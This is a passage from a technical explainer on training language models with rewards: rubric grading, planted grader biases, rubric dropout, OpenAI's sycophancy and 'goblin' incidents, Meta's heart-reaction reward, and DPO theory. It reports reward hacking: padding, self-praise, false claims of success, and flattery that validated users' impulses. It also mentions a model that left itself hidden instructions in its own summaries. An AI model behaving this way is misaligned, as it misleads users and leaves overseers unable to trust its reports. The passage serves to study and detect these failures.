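After training, the answers were nearly three times as long, up from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause was the balance of the rubrics, which put about 90% of the weight on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The share of safety disclaimers present rose from 26% to 60%, while the model met about half of the avoidance criteria both before and after training. This evidence is correlational because the team did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

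The graders without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so they were not neutral about length. The fall in factual correctness is therefore more worrying than the fall in conciseness. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline in answer quality under rubric training to adding up the marks. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a model can make up for missing the main decision by meeting easier criteria. In the paper's tests, ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria for getting the user's main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only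 "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

To fix this, the paper groups criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. If the first two battery criteria formed one group and the last two another, answer A would still earn 0.6 but answer B would drop to 0.4. Grouping the existing criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost score. The full method also cancels a group's credit when an answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the main-decision criteria, still well below the untrained model's score.

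*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward in another way, by taking a weighted harmonic mean of the rubric score and precision. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. If an answer meets every criterion but only 5 of its 20 sentences pass, its precision is 0.25 and the equally weighted mean is 0.4. In medical tests, GPT-5.4 preferred the model trained with this reward to the original 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% after ordinary rubric training. GPT-5.4 had the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' graders, so some of this gain may reflect the instructions' emphasis on conciseness.

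### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever a second grader found a chosen feature in the answer. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions.

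Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. It began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. The model found a feature sooner if that feature tended to occur in already good answers early in training. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

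The team also built an agent that reads training logs to find where hacking began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, and searches for the step where that shortcut became common. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias.

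### Dropping criteria at random

Some criteria, such as good organisation, recur across many prompts. A model that finds a shortcut to meeting one, like opening with a bulleted summary, gets credit for it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

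Randomly dropping criteria makes a lead that depends on one criterion less reliable than an equal lead spread over several, but it does not change which answer is ahead on average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, though they offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

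The models had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini graded their answers during training. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
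| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Without it, the 8B science model peaked at 67.5 and then lost about 21 points. With half the criteria dropped, the model peaked at 69.8 and then lost about 16. A developer who could afford the stronger grader would do better to stop training near the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which the team tried only on the 8B medical model, gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

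Nearly all the results come from single runs. The team trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout, and the second run averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be noise, but the larger science gains at 8B are more convincing.

Random removal works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. That range includes the 4B medical comparison, where ordinary dropout had done better in an earlier pair of runs.

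### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can become uninformative as well as exploitable. Once every sampled answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects GRPO's advantages. *RARE* (2026), which presents a method for open-ended writing, reports that more of the initial criteria reached this state as training went on.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during training. A language model compares pairs of answers and writes new criteria for differences the rubric misses. On tests that included graduate-level science questions, this gave gains of up to 8 percentage points over training only on human-written rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) used a similar approach for a model that writes research reports. When the model began to answer in Python code, the method produced criteria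 that penalised this, and the code became less common.

*RARE* provides the most controlled evidence. For each of three types of video script, it compares two copies of a partly trained model, one trained further with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts in all three cases, on fixed measures, but the comparisons lasted only 20 steps. Shan and Shao warn that over longer runs, a rubric and a generator that keep changing in response to each other may drift away from the original aim.

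### Adding rule-based checks

Programs can check some tasks only in part. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict what a computer system will return when an agent takes an action, such as entering a command. A grader rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total of up to 25. For some of the data, a rule-based program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The developers combine the rubric and rule-based rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1.

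The developers introduced the rule partly because the model had learned to praise itself by inserting claims that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. Self-praise cannot affect the program's check. But if the ratio describes a weighted average, failing that check lowers the reward by only 2.5 points, and a model could offset this by raising its rubric score by 2.8 points. The developers also told the grader to require exact matches where possible and hid the model's reasoning from it, so the rule's own contribution is unclear. Training was more stable with the combined reward than with two alternatives, one of which used a grader's judgment of whether the output could have come from a real system.

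The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, in which training with checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either type of reward alone.

### Written rubrics and trained reward models

*Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that a reward model compresses different preferences into one number, which can hide the reason for a score. A rubric grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues needed those verdicts to sort false credits by cause. But the grader is still a neural network, and the explanation it writes may not be what determined its verdict.

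Rubrics are also easier to correct. Once developers notice a problem, they can edit a criterion or the grader's instructions, whereas a reward model usually needs new comparisons and more training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model learned to state that its answers met the requirements without supplying the content. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers. When researchers had the same grader re-mark those answers and told it to give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

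The wording of a criterion affects how reliably graders apply it. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. A criterion can ask for a scientifically accurate explanation, which leaves the grader to judge what is accurate, or it can require the answer to mention hydrogen bonding. Different graders agreed more often on the more explicit criteria, though the study included only 59 of the vaguer ones.

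Models can exploit both reward models and rubrics through the length of their answers. A reward model can learn to penalise faults that nobody wrote down, if labelers consistently rejected answers with them, but it can also learn unintended preferences. A rubric's criteria are explicit, but it doesn't reward or penalise anything its writer left out.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

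| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Reward model | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward model with length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, rewritten prompts | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Without a length penalty, training on the reward model made answers so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits. Training on rubrics improved on the starting model only after the team rewrote vague prompts as specific scenarios, which let them specify in the criteria exactly what a good answer should contain.

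## Two reward errors that reached ChatGPT users

Most of the reward hacking described so far happened in experiments, but OpenAI has published accounts of two cases that reached the public through ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and from late 2025 several models in a row developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) says an update to the model was meant to make its personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says the update also changed the model's memory, the freshness of its data and its use of feedback.

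OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

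This can happen even if nobody changes the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply above a flattering one, while a predictor of users' approval scores the flattering one higher.

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total with 30% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

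Moving a tenth of the weight reverses the order, and training then favours flattery. Even a small lead is enough under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation. If these were the only two replies in a group, the higher-scoring one would get an advantage of 1 whether it led by 0.06 or 0.02. OpenAI didn't give the real weights or name the algorithm in its posts.

Besides paying compliments, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

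### Why the tests missed it

The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward was also built on users' approval.

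OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked on a Times project that interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more critical. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, and four said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the favourable metrics than to the testers' doubts.

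The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough complaints to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

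Rolling back the faulty update did not end the conflict between user approval and good advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released that August, validated users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

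### How much people approve of flattery

The best direct evidence on this comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got endorsement became 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality.

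That preference is modest, but a reward only has to be consistent to affect training. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. The results therefore can't distinguish a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. In either case, a reward based on ratings would favour the flattering reply.

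*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did something close to training a model on the ratings, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million replies to predict Love reactions, then used its prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

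| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, but they also tried to end conversations. Users often give a heart when they are leaving, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The lower weight looks like a reasonable compromise, though its gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from below 1% to about 19%.

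The mistake was maximising hearts, which the classifier predicted very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts.

Another Meta project had the same problem with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots that play characters, reports that users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, and tend not to click on early replies that ask for clarification. A model trained to predict the clicks therefore gives higher scores to flattery and long answers than to useful questions. The team used its predictions only as one of several scores for choosing which sampled replies to imitate, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Choosing replies this way is a weaker form of reward-weighted training.

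Supervised fine-tuning can also make models more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of openly available models, and found that supervised fine-tuning generally produced the largest increase. But on a test of whether models give up correct answers under pressure, fine-tuning left all three families less sycophantic than their base models.

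Changing the reward seems to move sycophancy in a predictable direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 GRPO runs that emphasised or suppressed particular values. Sycophancy ended higher than in a neutral run in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value, and lower in all 20 that suppressed one. Few of the runs individually differed clearly from the neutral one, but 39 of the 40 moved in the expected direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

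### A reward for nerdiness

The second incident began with a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the problem to an option called Nerdy. Its instructions described an enthusiastic, playful mentor, and a reward encouraged that style during training. The reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

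No test score fell and no training measurement jumped. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a test that grades answers one at a time cannot detect that a word has become too common across all of them. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

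A rise of 175% multiplies the frequency by 2.75. In the tilted distribution, a small reward bonus, roughly equal to β, is enough to cause this. Monitoring the KL divergence would not reveal the change. If one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before, the rise adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence.

The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

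The Nerdy instructions could account for part of that difference, since they ask for playful language. To find out what training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers containing either word. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. A sharper test would replace only the word "goblin" and score the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

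### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of ordinary answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.03%.

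This is roughly what one would expect from how a language model chooses words. It gives every next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's score about triples its probability, in any context. Equal proportional rises therefore suggest that training raised the score for "goblin" by a similar amount everywhere. Nothing in the reward penalised goblins outside the Nerdy personality, so the overuse of the word spread beyond it, much as the effects of cheating on coding tests spread in Anthropic's experiment.

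The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse answers that a model wrote during reward training as examples for supervised training. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, so the supervised loss also made mentions of goblins more probable, with no reward involved.

Training a model on its predecessor's answers would, by itself, only preserve a habit. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and engineers train its successor on a random sample of them, about 1% of the successor's answers should mention goblins. For the habit to grow, something has to favour it. If the selection process keeps answers with goblins 1.5 times as often as other answers, the rate rises to about 1.5% in the next model and 2.2% in the one after.

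OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the account of reused answers but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly.

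A model can also pick up habits from the conversations used as prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* describes an experiment in which the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

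OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request.

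### Different errors, different repairs

The thumbs-up reward did measure users' approval. Collecting more clicks, or predicting them more accurately, would have made it a better measure of approval but left the flattery in place. OpenAI needed a different goal, or at least a stronger reward to counteract this one.

The Nerdy reward had a reasonable aim but gave credit for an accidental feature, so better measurement would have helped. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a suitable routine check, which compares how often features such as emojis or stock phrases occur in high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A program could run this comparison for every word, including words like "goblin" that nobody would have thought to check.

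Users noticed the flattery within days because it affected so many conversations and could do harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, though those cases span a much longer period than the four days of the April update. The goblins were mostly a joke, which is probably why they lasted through several models.

### What a company's own account can establish

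Only OpenAI has records of which rewards it used, when it changed them and what its testers said. Its admission that it overruled the testers' doubts is believable because it embarrasses the company.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less secure. The company called it an early assessment, and several changes had gone in together. In its posts, OpenAI didn't report repeating the April training without the thumbs-up reward to measure how much flattery remained, and it gave no figure for how much flattery had increased. The March version was also sycophantic. If the thumbs-up reward was new in April, as OpenAI indicated in its post of 2 May, something else must have caused the earlier flattery. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up feedback as a normal part of its training.

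The evidence on the goblins is better, because OpenAI measured the habit during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. But the fall in goblin mentions after March came from withdrawing the personality, which also removed the instructions, so it doesn't show what the reward had contributed. Outsiders can confirm only parts of the account, such as the instruction to Codex, which Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* located in a file that OpenAI had posted publicly.

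Companies also choose which failures to write about. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing reports of misbehaviour sooner, whether or not it had explained or fixed the problem. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, describes the first six reports, including one about an unreleased model that, in 27 cases during training, left itself what amounted to hidden instructions in summaries of its own work. Publishing sooner gives outsiders more incidents to examine, but the reports will often lack the kind of audit that led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward.

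## Which of these signals a supervised loss could have carried

The goblin habit began with a reward, and supervised training on reused answers may then have carried it into later models. A supervised loss can apparently pass on some of the behavior a reward produces, which raises the question of whether the reward was needed to produce it.

The claim that rewards express what supervised losses cannot could mean that nobody has target outputs, that the score has no usable derivative, or that no supervised objective has the same optimum.

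Target outputs are missing less often than one might expect:

| Signal | Targets that engineers could have used | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and ROUGE | The human references | The score has no derivative |
| Molecules without sulphur | Sulphur-free molecules from ChEMBL | None |
| Small picture files | The smallest files in a large collection | Many would be nearly blank |
| Activity at the dopamine receptor | A few thousand known actives | Few examples to imitate |
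| Human preferences | Human-written answers | Good answers take skill and time |
| Checkable mathematics | Final answers | Nobody has written the working |

With a scorer, engineers can also use reward-weighted training to make the missing targets. This method doesn't need the derivative of the score, and its optimum can be the same tilted distribution as in penalised reward training. A supervised objective with the right optimum therefore exists for every signal in the table.

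Reaching that optimum may take far too much computation. Finding Celecoxib by filtering samples from REINVENT's reduced prior would have been impractical, but reward training found it quickly. DDPO also beat reward-weighted training in Black and colleagues' tests on images. Someone still has to build the scorer, which supplies information the original examples lacked. Whether training on filtered or reward-weighted samples counts as supervised learning is partly a matter of definition, since the loss is the ordinary supervised one but the examples come from the model.

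### Likelihood as a reward

Supervised training is also a special case of the policy gradient. Let p_data(x) be the probability of a text x in the data and p(x) its probability under the model. If the reward is the ratio of the two, the policy gradient becomes

Σ p(x) [p_data(x) / p(x)] ∇log p(x) = Σ p_data(x) ∇log p(x)

The right-hand side is the gradient of maximum likelihood training. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to earlier work by Che and colleagues.

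If a sentence makes up one in 1,000 of the texts in the data but only one in 100,000 of the model's outputs, its reward is 100. The reward falls to 1 once the model produces the sentence as often as it occurs in the data. A sentence that never occurs in the data has a reward of 0.

Maximum likelihood is a policy gradient, but it does not maximise any fixed reward. Its reward is the ratio of a sentence's probability in the data to its probability under the model, which falls as the model assigns the sentence more probability. A fixed reward would keep pushing a good sentence's probability up. The ratio averages 1 over the model's own outputs, provided the model can produce everything in the data, so training never raises the average reward.

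Nobody can compute the ratio for a particular sentence, because nobody knows p_data. Supervised training avoids this problem by averaging over examples. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues instead trained a discriminator to supply the reward, as SeqGAN did, hoping it would give useful scores to sentences unlike any in the data. Starting from random weights, their generator came close to a supervised model on several measures of quality and variety. It was much worse at predicting real news text, with a perplexity of 154 compared with 42 (lower is better), but supervised training has an advantage on this measure because it minimises perplexity directly.

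For rewards of 0 or 1, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO into supervised training on the model's own successful answers.

### Direct preference optimization

A human comparison seems to be a signal that only a reward could carry, because neither of the two answers has to be worth imitating. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a supervised loss can carry it too. Their method, DPO, starts from the tilted distribution:

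p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[p*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z

If we knew the optimal generator, we could therefore work out the reward, except for Z, which is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

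r(A) − r(B) = β log[p*(A) / p₀(A)] − β log[p*(B) / p₀(B)]

DPO starts from a formula that expresses the difference in reward between two responses in terms of p*, the generator that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It replaces p* with p, the generator being trained, and puts the difference into the loss that developers usually use for reward models, −log P(chosen over rejected). Here the loss adjusts the generator's parameters. Training needs no separate reward model or new samples.

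For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, so their ratio has grown by a factor of 4. With β = 1, DPO's formula gives an 80% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. With β = 0.1, it gives only 53%, and the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000 for that chance to reach 73%. A small β therefore moves the generator further from the reference model, just as a weak KL penalty does.

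Each update in direct preference optimization makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a larger step when the current model ranks the pair wrongly. Ordinary imitation training has no rejected answer to make less probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without the adjustment in step size.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that, under mild conditions, DPO can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the paper's tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

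### The equivalence theorems

Developers of leading models still train a reward model first, which is puzzling if a supervised loss can do the same job. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this puzzle precise by proving that training directly with a supervised loss and training a reward model first can produce the same generator.

Any generator q defines a reward, the log-probability log q(y) that it assigns to a text y. Suppose the reward model can represent these rewards and no others, and every stage of training finds its exact optimum. Then fitting a reward model to the comparisons gives the same function as fitting a generator to them directly, because both methods search the same set of functions using the same data.

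The second stage turns the reward back into a generator. Swamy and colleagues first consider an objective with a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread out the outputs are) instead of a KL penalty. If the reward is log q(y), then

average reward + entropy = average of [log q(y) − log p(y)] = −KL(p‖q)

This is largest when p equals q, so the second stage returns the generator that direct fitting would have found. A second theorem covers the usual KL penalty, where the two-stage route produces the same generator as DPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the best possible generator.

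Another of their theorems concerns SPIN, a method that treats human-written examples as the winners of comparisons and the model's own samples as the losers. For a simple version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in ordinary supervised training. The samples contribute nothing on average, for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

In information theory, using a reward model seems to be a disadvantage. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about the source of the data. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from their comparisons, so its scores for new texts add no human judgment, and training may have lost some of the original information.

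That argument applies to rewards learned from a fixed dataset, but not to a program that runs unit tests, because each run on new code provides information that no earlier example contained.

### Why the two-stage route still wins

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the direct route, they ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the two-stage route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both routes used the same starting model, optimiser and settings.

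GPT-4o judged the summaries and preferred those from the two-stage route. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. The second stage also improved generators already trained with DPO, without any new human data, and it improved them more than another pass of DPO over the original comparisons did.

The researchers considered several explanations before offering their own:

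- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model that labels them learned from the old comparisons, so they contain no new information about preferences.
- The direct route might fail to keep the generator close to the reference model. But both routes used the same form of regularisation.
- Extra samples might make the optimum easier to find. But nearly tripling the data for the second stage, by adding prompts, barely changed the results.
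- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But the second stage still helped when all the training summaries came from a single generator.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar texts. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

One explanation is that checking an output is often simpler to learn than producing one. To judge paths through a maze, for example, a model only has to learn that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn to walk through the maze directly, it needs examples that cover the right turn at every position. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model may get the rule right when a generator trained on the same data does not. The second stage, which trains the generator against the reward model, then has to consider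 only generators that are optimal for some simple rule.

This is compatible with the theorems, which assume that both searches find the same best fit and do not address which functions are easier to learn. It also fits another result from the summary experiments, in which reward models much smaller than the generator picked its best summaries nearly as well as models of the same size, and larger ones did no better.

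If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first asked for summaries of only two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge. The second stage improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. To predict that score, a reward model would have to encode the human summary, and a model that encoded it could generate it. The second stage brought no improvement, although another pass of DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

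DPO's formula assigns a text the reward β log[p(y)/p₀(y)], which is usually less accurate than a separate reward model. One suggested reason is that a generator has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, proving that a generator can rank every right answer above every wrong one even if its chance of producing a right answer remains tiny.

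In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned through DPO, a supervised loss, to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. DPO's reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the DPO-trained model never generated a valid route.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap between DPO's reward and a separate reward model to wording. Training that makes an answer more probable may not make a paraphrase of it more probable, and may even make it less so. A separate reward model scores an answer from an internal representation, which is often similar for the answer and its paraphrase. In tests with six language models, DPO's reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as accurate or better on mathematics and code.

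This explanation also fits Swamy and colleagues' two tests, because two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L is based on exact word matches. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of when a separate reward model helps than of why it helps.

### Maximum likelihood for checkable answers

For answers that a program can check, the ideal supervised objective is the log-likelihood of a right answer, log p, where p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, whatever working it uses. Engineers cannot compute log p directly, because p is a sum over every possible piece of working, so they train on the expected reward, which is p itself.

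*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through a standard series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. The first term of the series is p − 1, which has the same gradient as p, so ordinary reward training keeps only that term. The later terms reward at least one success in two attempts, in three attempts, and so on.

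If p is a prompt's pass rate, the gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so likelihood weights each prompt by 1/p, while expected reward weights all prompts equally. For two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the likelihood weights are 2 and 100. Raising either pass rate by 0.01 adds 0.01 to that prompt's expected reward, but it adds about 0.02 to the log-likelihood for the first prompt and 0.69 for the second.

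GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours very easy questions as well as very hard ones, whereas likelihood favours only the hard ones:

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | Likelihood, first 16 terms | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

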